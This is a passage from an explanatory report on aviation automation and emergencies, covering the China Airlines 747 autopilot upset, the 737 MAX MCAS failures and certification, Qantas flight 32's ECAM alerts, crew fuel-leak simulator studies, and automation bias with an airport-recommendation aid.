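For more than a minute, the autopilot used most of its control movement while the bank angle hardly changed. The heading had drifted only about 4 degrees by 10:14. The control wheel in front of the captain was turning, but he was not holding it and did not normally include it in his instrument scan. He was watching the falling airspeed while the flight engineer tried to restart the engine far above the altitude limit for a restart.

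When the autopilot reached its limit, it stayed engaged and held the wheel there while the aircraft rolled the other way. At 10:14:50, 67 seconds later, the captain switched it off to lower the nose faster. He had not applied any rudder. Over the next few seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed most of what was opposing the roll.

The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, losing more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud. Forces during the dive had torn off parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely at San Francisco, and only two people were seriously injured.

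The NTSB found that the main cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to watch the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and said the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The training manual's procedure was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot and trim the aircraft by hand before re-engaging the autopilot. This would have countered the failed engine and shown the captain how much extra control input the autopilot needed.

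This is a clearer case of automation worsening an emergency than flight 447. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing force needed to hold the wings level, and the crew had more than three minutes to react. The captain had almost 15,500 flight hours and had practised engine failures many times in the simulator. It was about 2:14 a.m. in Taiwan, but the investigators did not find evidence that fatigue had impaired him. Even so, hand flying at 41,000 feet on three engines would have taken attention that he also needed for the engine, so it might have led to other errors.

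### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise make a sudden handover harder to manage. Startle is a reflex response to a sudden, intense event such as a loud alarm. It usually fades within seconds, but it can make a pilot move the controls too sharply. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) describes surprise as perceiving that reality does not match one's understanding. Surprise can last much longer, because it ends only when the person finds an explanation that fits.

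A practised pilot responds to a familiar signal almost automatically. A less familiar signal takes longer because the pilot has to recognise which rule applies. If no known rule seems to fit, the pilot has to work out what is happening, which is slow and leaves less attention for flying. On flight 447, the alarm that caught the pilots' attention concerned the autopilot, not the airspeed. It alerted them to a consequence of the fault, and several more consequences appeared before they had found the cause.

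High workload can also keep people from taking in a warning. When sight and sound seem to conflict, people tend to trust what they see, so a pilot whose display directs him to raise the nose may disregard a spoken stall warning. This may explain why two pilots did not mention a warning that sounded for almost a minute, but the recordings cannot show what they heard or believed.

The China Airlines crew also rejected correct information. When the horizon on the captain's attitude display turned on its side, he compared it with the first officer's display and the standby instrument. All three showed the same attitude, but the crew thought it was impossible and concluded that the displays had failed. The NTSB attributed this to spatial disorientation, a false sense of which way is up.

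Normal training is a poor test of this because pilots know what the exercise is for. Unpredictable practice like Landman's may help, but no simulator can make pilots believe their lives are at stake.

### What crews did when the fuel automation failed

From 2012 to 2015, the European Union funded Man4Gen ("Manual Operation of 4th Generation Airliners"), in which groups from Airbus and Boeing worked with universities and research institutes to study how crews respond to unexpected situations. The study by Mohrmann and colleagues ran alongside it at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory that led the project, and received some of the same EU funding. It looked at the fuel system, which on an A330 needs almost no attention from the crew.

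Ten pairs of working A330 pilots flew a simulated Atlantic crossing without knowing the purpose of the study. One of the two fuel-management computers was out of service before departure, which the rules allowed. During the flight the other one failed, and the fuel system began to leak 1.5 kilograms per second. The computer failures made the leak harder to find because the pilots could easily blame them for odd fuel readings. The autopilot worked normally, so the crews had to manage the fuel and diagnose the problem themselves but did not have to fly by hand.

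Each session ended when the crew settled on a diversion plan, and the researchers then calculated how much fuel would have been left on arrival. The best and worst results in the table do not necessarily come from the same crews.

| Measure | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on arrival | 4,470 kg | 500 kg short |
| Share of the fuel that could leak that did leak | 41% | 94% |
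| Distance flown beyond the minimum to the nearest suitable airport | 6% | 49% |

Seven crews would have arrived with at least 2,500 kilograms of fuel. Two would have had about 400 and 500 kilograms left, enough for perhaps 30 to 70 nautical miles at the rates the crews were burning fuel, and one would have run out. The leak could drain the difference between the best and worst crews' fuel in about 55 minutes. All the pilots held the same qualification for the aircraft, and the researchers could not trace the differences directly to rank, experience or crew make-up.

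The better crews tended to understand how the fuel system worked and what the checklists could not do. They checked each other's actions and compared the displays with other evidence. Weaker crews waited for another warning, reset the computers repeatedly or assumed that a checklist would eventually explain the problem. Some distrusted the automation so much that they blamed the computers for everything, and so they also failed to recognize the leak. Neither trusting nor distrusting the automation helped unless the crew could check what it showed in some other way.

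The experiment suggests, but does not prove, a link between these habits and the results. The researchers ranked ten crews on each measure and compared what they had done, and with so few crews some patterns could arise by chance. They reduced one source of bias by classifying the behaviour before they knew how each crew had performed. But no crew flew the same leak with a simpler, manually operated fuel system, so the experiment shows how widely crews differ after a handover, but not how much the automation itself worsened their performance.

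Man4Gen also produced a guide for complex situations, which Flying adapted. Under the guide, pilots should first stabilise the flight path, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan that gives them more time. Only then should they try to identify the situation, and if several explanations remain possible, they should prepare for the worst case. They then act, check the effect and make a longer-term plan.

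The order matters because a crew can often make an aircraft safe before they understand what is wrong with it. On flight 447, the pilot monitoring began to diagnose the fault while the aircraft was climbing out of control. The guide also suggests using the autopilot if available, which frees attention for the diagnosis. That advice suits a fuel leak but would have been dangerous on the China Airlines flight, where the crew first needed to know how much control input the autopilot was applying. The Flying article gives no figures on how much the guide improves crews' performance. An NLR specialist told the magazine that pilots need thorough training to use it because structured decision-making does not come naturally.

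### Better ways to hand over

Autopilots sometimes need to disconnect. An autopilot acting on a falsely low airspeed might lower the nose or add power until the aircraft flew dangerously fast, and one acting on a falsely high airspeed might raise the nose until the aircraft stalled. In December 2010 the European regulator told A330 crews who had lost airspeed not to reconnect the autopilot until the readings had been consistent for 30 seconds, because reconnecting too early could cause a sudden, uncontrolled change in pitch. Automation that kept acting on a false reading contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes.

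When some of its data is bad, automation could keep flying on the rest instead of leaving everything to the crew, because some information usually survives a failure. On flight 447, the aircraft still had valid attitude measurements and working engines. An automatic mode could in principle have held a safe pitch angle and thrust, as pilots are supposed to do under the unreliable airspeed procedure, while alerting the crew that the speeds disagreed. The longest speed error lasted about a minute, so such a mode might have kept the aircraft safe until the fault ended.

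The A330 already did part of what a staged handover would do. Its pitch control tended to hold the flight path, and the thrust stayed fixed until a pilot changed it. But the fixed thrust was too low, and nothing kept the pilot from pulling the nose up. A staged handover would have to set a suitable thrust as well as hold the attitude. It would also have to alert the pilots clearly, or it could mask the fault. Engineers would have to test it in turbulence and with damaged aircraft, where normally safe pitch and thrust settings might be unsafe.

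Another approach is to give the crew a substitute for the missing information. Airbus offers a backup speed scale that uses the angle of attack, rather than the pitot probes, to show whether the aircraft is flying too slowly or too fast. The original version is meant for use below 25,000 feet, after the crew has switched off all three air data units, so it would have been little use to the crew of flight 447 at 35,000 feet. The French investigators recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack itself. Such a display can help only if pilots look at it and understand it, and the safe range of angles is narrow at high altitude.

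Early warning is most useful when the automation slowly approaches the limit of its control movement. On the China Airlines 747, an alert could have sounded when the autopilot reached two-thirds of its limit, about 15 degrees of wheel. The wheel passed that point between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, so the captain would have had at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit, and at least 100 seconds before he disconnected it. The alert would need a short delay so that turbulence did not constantly set it off. It would not have given the crew of flight 447 similar warning, because their autopilot disconnected about a second after the airspeed readings first went wrong.

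The investigators of flight 447 recommended changes to what happens after the automation suddenly disconnects. They asked regulators to consider a specific warning for when the computers detect that speeds disagree, and to review the logic that had silenced the stall warning at low measured speeds. They also questioned whether flight directors should reappear without action from the crew, and proposed that the flight directors either disappear or give suitable guidance when a stall warning sounds. These changes would make it easier for pilots to see which limit the automation has reached and would remove misleading cues, without requiring the automation to handle situations beyond its limits.

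## When automation acts on false data

An autopilot that disconnects sounds an alarm, so the crew knows that it has stopped flying the aircraft. Automation that receives a false measurement can keep working, responding as designed to a situation that does not exist. The crew then has to notice that something is moving the controls wrongly, find out what it is and stop it, while the same false measurement may be setting off other warnings.

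Cooke endorses the term "systemic automation failure" for such cases in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* and discusses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, and regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide.

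### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, is a version of an airliner that dates from 1967, and has larger engines than the previous version. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, explains how these engines led Boeing to add software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. US rules govern how the force needed to pull the control column changes as a pilot tightens a turn, and do not allow that force to decrease as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the new engines and their casings would probably make the handling worse in these respects.

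When the angle of attack is high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser at the tail so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder to hold it up. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), its purpose is to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. This also had a commercial benefit, because pilots moving from the older model would have needed simulator training if the 737 MAX had pitched very differently.

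JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. After the aircraft turned out to behave unacceptably in low-speed stalls, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016 and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much.

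### One sensor and a repeating command

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and each of its two flight control computers received data from the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS at a time, and the two normally switched after each flight. MCAS therefore relied on a single sensor on any one flight, although comparing its readings with the other sensor's could have exposed an error.

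A false high reading made MCAS move the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, so it could reach its 2.5-degree limit in about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser, but using the switches reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS started again and could move the stabiliser up to another 2.5 degrees from wherever it was. This cycle could repeat, with no limit on the total movement.

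Boeing expected pilots to hold the switch until the aircraft was back in trim, holding its path without a push or pull on the column. But with the flaps up, the switches moved the stabiliser at only 0.2 degrees per second, so undoing a full activation took about 12.5 seconds. A pilot who pressed for two seconds would recover 0.4 degrees, and a second full activation would then leave the stabiliser 4.6 degrees out of position. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one activation, so a few short presses could leave the aircraft further out of trim than none.

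On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off electric nose-down trim. MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard on the MAX while MCAS was active.

### The crew that landed

On 28 October 2018, after repeated airspeed and altitude faults, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. A correct installation test would have revealed the error. KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done the test successfully, and the engineer's photographs of the test showed equipment from another aircraft.

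That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 043. The captain's stick shaker started just after takeoff, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared both displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

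After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and moved two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser's motor. When he switched the power back on, the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight and landed after about 96 minutes with the stick shaker still going.

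The captain knew before departure that the engineer had replaced the sensor, and he had a third pilot to help, but the crew still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. The captain then reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light for the controls, but did not mention the stick shaker or that the crew had used the cut-off switches. KNKT thought he had not understood how the symptoms were connected. Maintenance staff flushed the pressure lines for the airspeed and altitude instruments, which could not fix the sensor, and released the aircraft for flight.

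The AOA DISAGREE message, designed to appear when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors differed, might have interrupted this sequence of events. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for a later update. KNKT concluded that, had the message appeared, the crew would most likely have reported it, which would have led engineers to check the sensor's readings.

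### The crew that crashed

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's faults. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the speed and altitude warnings followed. The captain kept flying with the instruments on the faulty side and asked for the steps pilots do from memory when airspeed is unreliable. The first officer did not do them, and began reading the checklist nearly four minutes later.

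The crew raised the flaps about two minutes after takeoff, and automatic trim then pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain ordered the flaps out again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so the crew had a remedy for more than two and a half minutes without knowing it. They then raised the flaps again, with no recorded discussion.

Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times while the captain was flying, and he countered each activation with nose-up trim. MCAS ran for a recorded total of about 95 seconds and the captain trimmed for about 120 seconds, keeping the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The stabiliser's position indicator, on which a lower number means more nose-down, read 5.4 units.

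| Local time | MCAS active | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest stabiliser reading | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In less than a minute, the first officer applied 10 seconds of trim to counter 23 seconds of trim from MCAS. The pull reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a short two-handed pull. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and it hit the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff.

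KNKT linked the first officer's short presses to earlier training records that noted difficulty handling the aircraft. But the captain, whose records were better on this point, did not find the cause either. The crew did not declare an emergency, and controllers gave them eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem. Two flights are too few to show which difference mattered most. On flight 043, it may have been the third pilot, the knowledge of the new sensor or the early decision to let the pilot with good instruments fly.

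### How much worse MCAS made the fault

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the MAX's flight manual. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left angle-of-attack reading rose to 74.5 degrees, while the right one was 15.3. The stick shaker started and stayed on until near the end of the flight.

According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary findings, the flight recorder showed four automatic nose-down commands. The crew countered with electric trim and then used the cut-off switches, as the crew of flight 043 had done. But they found that trimming by hand did not work. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

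JATR's analysis suggests that a crew may be unable to turn the trim wheel by hand because the force needed grows with speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. If the crew cuts power to the electric trim before bringing the aircraft back into trim, the electric switches stop working and the wheel may be too hard to turn. Whether the remedy worked therefore depended on when the crew used it and how fast the aircraft was flying, so a pilot could follow the right procedure and still be in danger.

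Older 737s had the same kind of angle-of-attack system but no MCAS. Boeing's records list 26 flights of these aircraft between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated. Eighteen returned to their departure airport, three diverted, four continued to their destination, and Boeing did not know what the crew of the other flight had decided. Two of the three MAX flights with a false angle-of-attack reading crashed.

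The comparison is flawed because Boeing's list includes flight 043 but not flight 610, so it may omit other flights that ended in accidents. The list also does not establish that a bad sensor caused every activation. The way MCAS works is stronger evidence than the counts. An older 737 with the same fault would also have confused its crew with a stick shaker and conflicting speeds, but it had no MCAS to keep pushing the nose down. MCAS therefore almost certainly made the emergency worse.

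### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing had to judge how serious it would be if MCAS activated when it should not. Boeing studied this in a simulator in 2012 and rated the failure in normal flight "major", the second-lowest of four grades. Only the two highest grades, hazardous and catastrophic, require a manufacturer to trace systematically which faults could cause the failure. KNKT argued that such an analysis could have exposed MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

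The simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly, and no pilot had to deal with a false angle of attack, the stick shaker and conflicting speeds at once. Boeing kept the classification after it raised MCAS's limit to 2.5 degrees. KNKT found that the tests had never let MCAS move the stabiliser that far, although Boeing refers to a low-speed simulator evaluation in which the failure was rated minor. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would trim the aircraft fully each time.

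Boeing's estimate of pilots' reaction time came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot is supposed to allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before reacting. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to use this as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond correctly. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser by just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome without trouble.

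JATR found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure dates from a period when crews constantly watched the autopilot, and it was already in a 1968 FAA circular. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. JATR cited studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In another study it cited, an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, Boeing 747 pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows even when they expected the event.

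The Lion Air recordings show that both crews pulled back on the column within about three seconds, as Boeing had assumed. But Boeing had also assumed that they would promptly trim away the resulting force. The captain of flight 610 did not trim until ten seconds after the first activation began and eight seconds after the second, and a full activation lasts only about nine seconds. KNKT pointed out that the pilots were reacting to a heavy column, not to MCAS, which their manuals and training did not mention.

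JATR found that Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual. Boeing reasoned that crews would not normally encounter it and already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. But the transition course did not repeat that procedure, and no cockpit indication pointed directly to it. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheels, which turn whenever the stabiliser moves. MCAS kept stopping and starting, which probably made the problem look less like a runaway stabiliser.

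### Meeting the specification

Apart from the missing alert, the software worked as Boeing had specified. On flight 610, MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so it trimmed the nose down. When a pilot interrupted it, it reset and trimmed again. Testing MCAS against its specification would not have revealed a fault, because the specification did not cover false input.

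The certification process had a similar gap. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the FAA concentrates on the changes and the areas they affect. MCAS was new, but the angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not alter them. JATR recommended that reviewers also examine the parts that affect a change, which would have included the sensors. It warned that compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety", because regulators cannot foresee every interaction between systems.

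Boeing's compliance was also open to question. JATR found that nobody had assessed MCAS under the rule on how equipment suits its crew. It also could not rule out that MCAS worked partly as a stall protection system, which FAA guidance does not accept if a single fault can trigger it. In one safety calculation, Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure was no more likely than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a fault by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, which allowed the fault itself to be as likely as 1 in 10,000. JATR considered that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this purpose.

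The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and it received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups. JATR believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. It also believed the analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

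### Reducing the harm from a false input

The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the MAX's safety issues. To limit the harm from false data, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false angle of attack, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. Boeing also revised the crew manuals and training.

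The two sensors differed by 21 degrees on flight 610 and by 59 degrees on flight 302, so comparing them should have been enough to keep MCAS off on both flights. Two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but that hardly matters for MCAS, because it can switch off when they disagree. Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as minor, and the aircraft showed no unsafe behaviour in later test turns without it, at up to about twice the force of gravity. A system that must keep working needs at least three independent sources, so that it can outvote a bad one.

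Sensors can still fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two sensors gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors will be wrong on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, such as the same calibration mistake, both will be wrong about once in 10 million flights, a thousand times as often. Ice was probably a shared cause of sensor failures on Air France flight 447.

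When the comparison fails to catch an error, the outcome depends on how much control the system has and how often it can act again. The recordings from flight 610 give a rough idea of how much the one-activation limit would help. One full activation from the captain's last setting of 5.4 units would have taken the stabiliser to about 2.9. The first officer was pulling with 65 pounds of force when the reading was 2.9. That is within the 75-pound limit for a short two-handed pull, but far above the 10 pounds that the rules allow for a long one. The controls would have been heavy, but the crew could probably have held the aircraft level while they trimmed. The pull could be greater at higher speed, so Boeing's promise that pilots can always override MCAS with the column also matters.

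Limiting how far a system can control the aircraft also limits how much it can help in a real emergency. Envelope protection can override a pilot's command, and pilots lose control much less often in aircraft that have it. Designers must weigh the accidents a system prevents when its data is right against the harm it can do when its data is wrong. For MCAS, the risk clearly outweighed the benefit, since it only adjusted how the controls felt in rare manoeuvres but could fly the aircraft into the sea if its sensor failed.

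The crew must be able to see what the system is doing and stop it. On the MAX, pilots could feel a heavy column and see the trim wheels turn, but the alerts were about airspeed and altitude. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use a pair of switches from a procedure for a different fault. A working AOA DISAGREE message would have directed attention to the sensor but not explained why the nose kept dropping. An alert that named MCAS and the switches would have helped more.

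Visibility helps only if the crew has time to act on it. The Nord 262's crew lost a healthy engine's thrust just after takeoff, so even a perfect explanation would have left them little time. JATR therefore recommended that designers remove hazards where they can and rely on pilots' actions as little as possible. Where a design does depend on pilots, JATR wanted manufacturers to justify the response times they assume for each failure, taking into account all the alerts that would accompany it. In September 2019 the NTSB had also called for better flight testing of such systems, according to Insurance Journal (2019). A realistic test of MCAS would have fed it a false angle of attack, so that unwarned pilots faced the stick shaker, conflicting airspeed readings and repeated trim all at once.

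## Alerts, checklists and AI advice during an emergency

MCAS moved the stabiliser by itself. Many other systems only give advice, through alerts, checklists or recommendations, and the pilots decide what to do. An emergency leaves the pilots little time to read the advice, judge it and carry it out. This weakens the apparent safety advantage of these systems, which is that bad advice does no harm until somebody acts on it.

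### One engine failure on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after takeoff, as it climbed through 7,000 feet, the crew heard two bangs. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), an oil fire inside the inner left engine had separated a turbine disc from its shaft. The disc sped up and burst, and the pieces broke through the engine casing.

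Debris damaged about 650 wires in two places, along the front of the left wing and in the belly. Some of the wires in the belly were backups for those in the wing, so several systems lost both their main and backup wiring. The aircraft lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the generators on two engines, the slats on the front of the wings, part of its braking, the autothrust and the ability to dump fuel. Fuel was leaking from the left wing. The autopilot still worked.

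ECAM, the Airbus alerting system, presented the damage to the crew as a queue of checklists. When ECAM detects a fault, it displays the fault's name and a procedure. Red marks faults that need immediate action, and amber marks less urgent ones. The most important fault comes first, and a new, more serious one interrupts the checklist in progress. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. Airbus expects crews to finish each procedure before starting the next.

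The first message was about an overheating turbine. The crew had to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire warning appeared for a second or two and vanished, and the 30 seconds began again. They shut the engine down and tried twice to discharge each of its two fire extinguisher bottles, but got no confirmation that either had worked.

The pilots considered returning to Singapore immediately. Because they could control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, they decided to circle near the airport while they dealt with the messages. They told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50.

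About nine minutes after the failure, the crew saw that an upcoming ECAM message concerned the yellow hydraulic system. The two engines on the right wing power that system, and all the damage seemed to be on the left, so the pilots wondered whether the debris had damaged ECAM as well. They called up the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed what they saw and concluded that ECAM was probably working. From then on they dealt with its messages as they appeared. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had matched a real condition of the aircraft.

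The fuel system took longest to understand. The crew once kept the fuel display up for eight minutes. Following one procedure, they reset the computer that manages the fuel, which brought back fuel checklists they had already completed. Meanwhile, the second officer had gone into the cabin to look at the wing. A passenger who flew for the same airline pointed out the fuel leak, which was visible on the entertainment screens through a camera on the tail fin.

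The crew then departed from the checklists. They had begun one fuel transfer as part of the engine procedure, but decided against any more because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. Even when an alert is correct, the procedure that comes with it may be unsuitable. A procedure for moving fuel between tanks assumes that the tanks, pipes and valves are sound, and the crew had no sensor readings to confirm this. Leaving the fuel where it was also carried a risk, because an unbalanced aircraft is harder to control. In simulator tests after the accident, pilots could control the aircraft at every imbalance they tried, so the crew's decision probably added little risk.

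The aircraft's landing calculator caused a different problem. It multiplies the normal landing distance by a factor for each failed system and adds a safety margin. The spare pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes over that weight. The program gave "no result" because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. When they entered the true, higher weight, it calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare.

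The landing-distance program applied its safety margin once for every failed system at or below the maximum landing weight, but only once in total above it. With a hypothetical margin of 5 per cent, nine failures would lengthen the calculated distance by 55 per cent at or below that weight and by 5 per cent above it. Adding a margin for each failure was reasonable when one system had failed, but gave a useless result when nine had. Airbus has since changed the program.

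The captain flew the last 800 feet by hand after the autopilot disconnected for the second time on the approach. Two alerts warned him that the aircraft was low on energy, and he added thrust each time. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway, and nobody on board was hurt. The crew could not shut down the outer left engine, which ran for another three hours. ECAM delays some messages until after the last engine has stopped, so they still had not appeared while firefighters were trying to stop that engine with foam.

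It is hard to say whether the alerts made this emergency worse. They gave the crew an accurate, ordered account of damage that no pilot could have seen from the cockpit. They also occupied two pilots for most of an hour while the aircraft leaked fuel. The ATSB later found that a flash fire had started inside a wing tank and gone out because conditions there could not sustain it. The crew did not know about the fire when they chose to circle. But an immediate landing would have meant using damaged brakes and flight controls before anyone knew what still worked.

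The flight also had the unusual advantage of five pilots in the cockpit, because a check captain was in training and another was supervising him. The ATSB thought the normal crew would probably have responded similarly, but might have needed longer or dropped less important tasks. Above all, the crew had time to read because the aircraft kept flying on autopilot. The Air France crew did not have that time, because they had to fly by hand while ECAM listed the consequences of blocked probes.

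### Extra work at the busiest time

Researchers call automation clumsy when it saves pilots work in quiet phases of a flight and adds work in busy ones. A flight's total workload can hide this problem. Suppose a system saves a crew five minutes of monitoring in each hour of an eight-hour flight, but adds 20 minutes of work in the half hour after a failure. Even on a flight with a failure, the crew does 20 minutes less work in total. But if they already had 25 minutes of work to do in that half hour, they now have 45, and they can't use the time saved during cruise to do it.

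The fuel system on flight 32 fits this description. On an ordinary flight the computers move the fuel, and the pilots have almost nothing to do. After the engine burst, the pilots had to work out which parts of a complicated system still worked, and the reset made them deal with some checklists twice. The landing calculator also normally saves work by taking its data from the aircraft's other computers. The spare pilots were using a separate laptop, so they had to enter the failures by hand and then work out why there was no answer.

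ECAM as a whole is harder to classify, because the damage caused most of the pilots' work on flight 32. Without ECAM, they would have had to find each fault on the instruments and look up its checklist themselves. ECAM also reduces clumsiness by putting urgent procedures first and holding back many alerts during takeoff and the initial climb, when a minor message would distract the pilots.

Automated checklists should help most when one part fails in a way that the designers foresaw. The sensors identify the fault, the right procedure appears without a search, and the display keeps the pilots' place if somebody interrupts them. When many faults occur at once, each procedure may still be right on its own, but nobody has tested them in that combination, and the pilots have to notice if a step no longer makes sense.

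Checklists also leave much of the work to the crew, who must still decide where to land after securing the aircraft. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz argue that a system could gather and combine the facts for that decision. They work at the German Aerospace Centre on single-pilot cockpits, where failures place the highest demands on the pilot. Gathering facts is a good task to automate because it takes pilots a long time and computers do it quickly. It is less clear that the system should also recommend an airport.

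### Recommending an airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested four versions of a tablet aid for choosing an airport in an emergency. Thirty-two airline pilots, eight for each version, each flew three emergencies alone in a simulated Airbus A320. All four versions had a table of nearby airports with the weather, the runways, the flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The first version showed only this table, which appeared when the emergency began. The second also recommended up to three airports. The third made no recommendations, but it showed the table throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. The fourth showed the highlighted table in normal flight and gave recommendations once the emergency began.

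The researchers call the aid AI, but it had learned nothing from data. It gave each airport a score,

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where each *s* measures how well the airport meets one criterion, such as remaining fuel, and each *w* is the weight that the researchers gave that criterion. Falling short of a criterion cost more points than exceeding it earned. A factor that the researchers left out has, in effect, a weight of zero, however serious it becomes.

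The aid had the relevant facts for the first emergency, an engine failure after takeoff from Geneva. It recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. The pilots with only the table took longest to decide. In the second emergency, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and the aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers had expected pilots to resist this recommendation because a focus group had preferred to stay in Europe, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots with only the table also chose it, so the aid cannot explain the choice.

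In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the other aircraft bound for Hamburg, which also had to divert. In the real event that inspired the test, Hanover ran out of space. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering this traffic.

| Version of the aid | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the table alone | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
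|---|---|---|
| Table alone | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight | 99 seconds | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 119 seconds | 3 of 8 |

This is mild automation bias. The pilots were free to reject Hanover, they had plenty of time, and the researchers had told them that the aid considered only what was in the table. The traffic problem was not obscure, since the focus group of four pilots had raised it unprompted.

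Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the direction of the pilots' reasoning. A pilot without a recommendation starts from the situation, thinks of possible airports and compares them, whereas a pilot given one tends to start from the recommended airport and look for reasons to reject it. Checking the table more carefully will not reveal a reason that is missing from it. In the group given only recommendations, just two pilots thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

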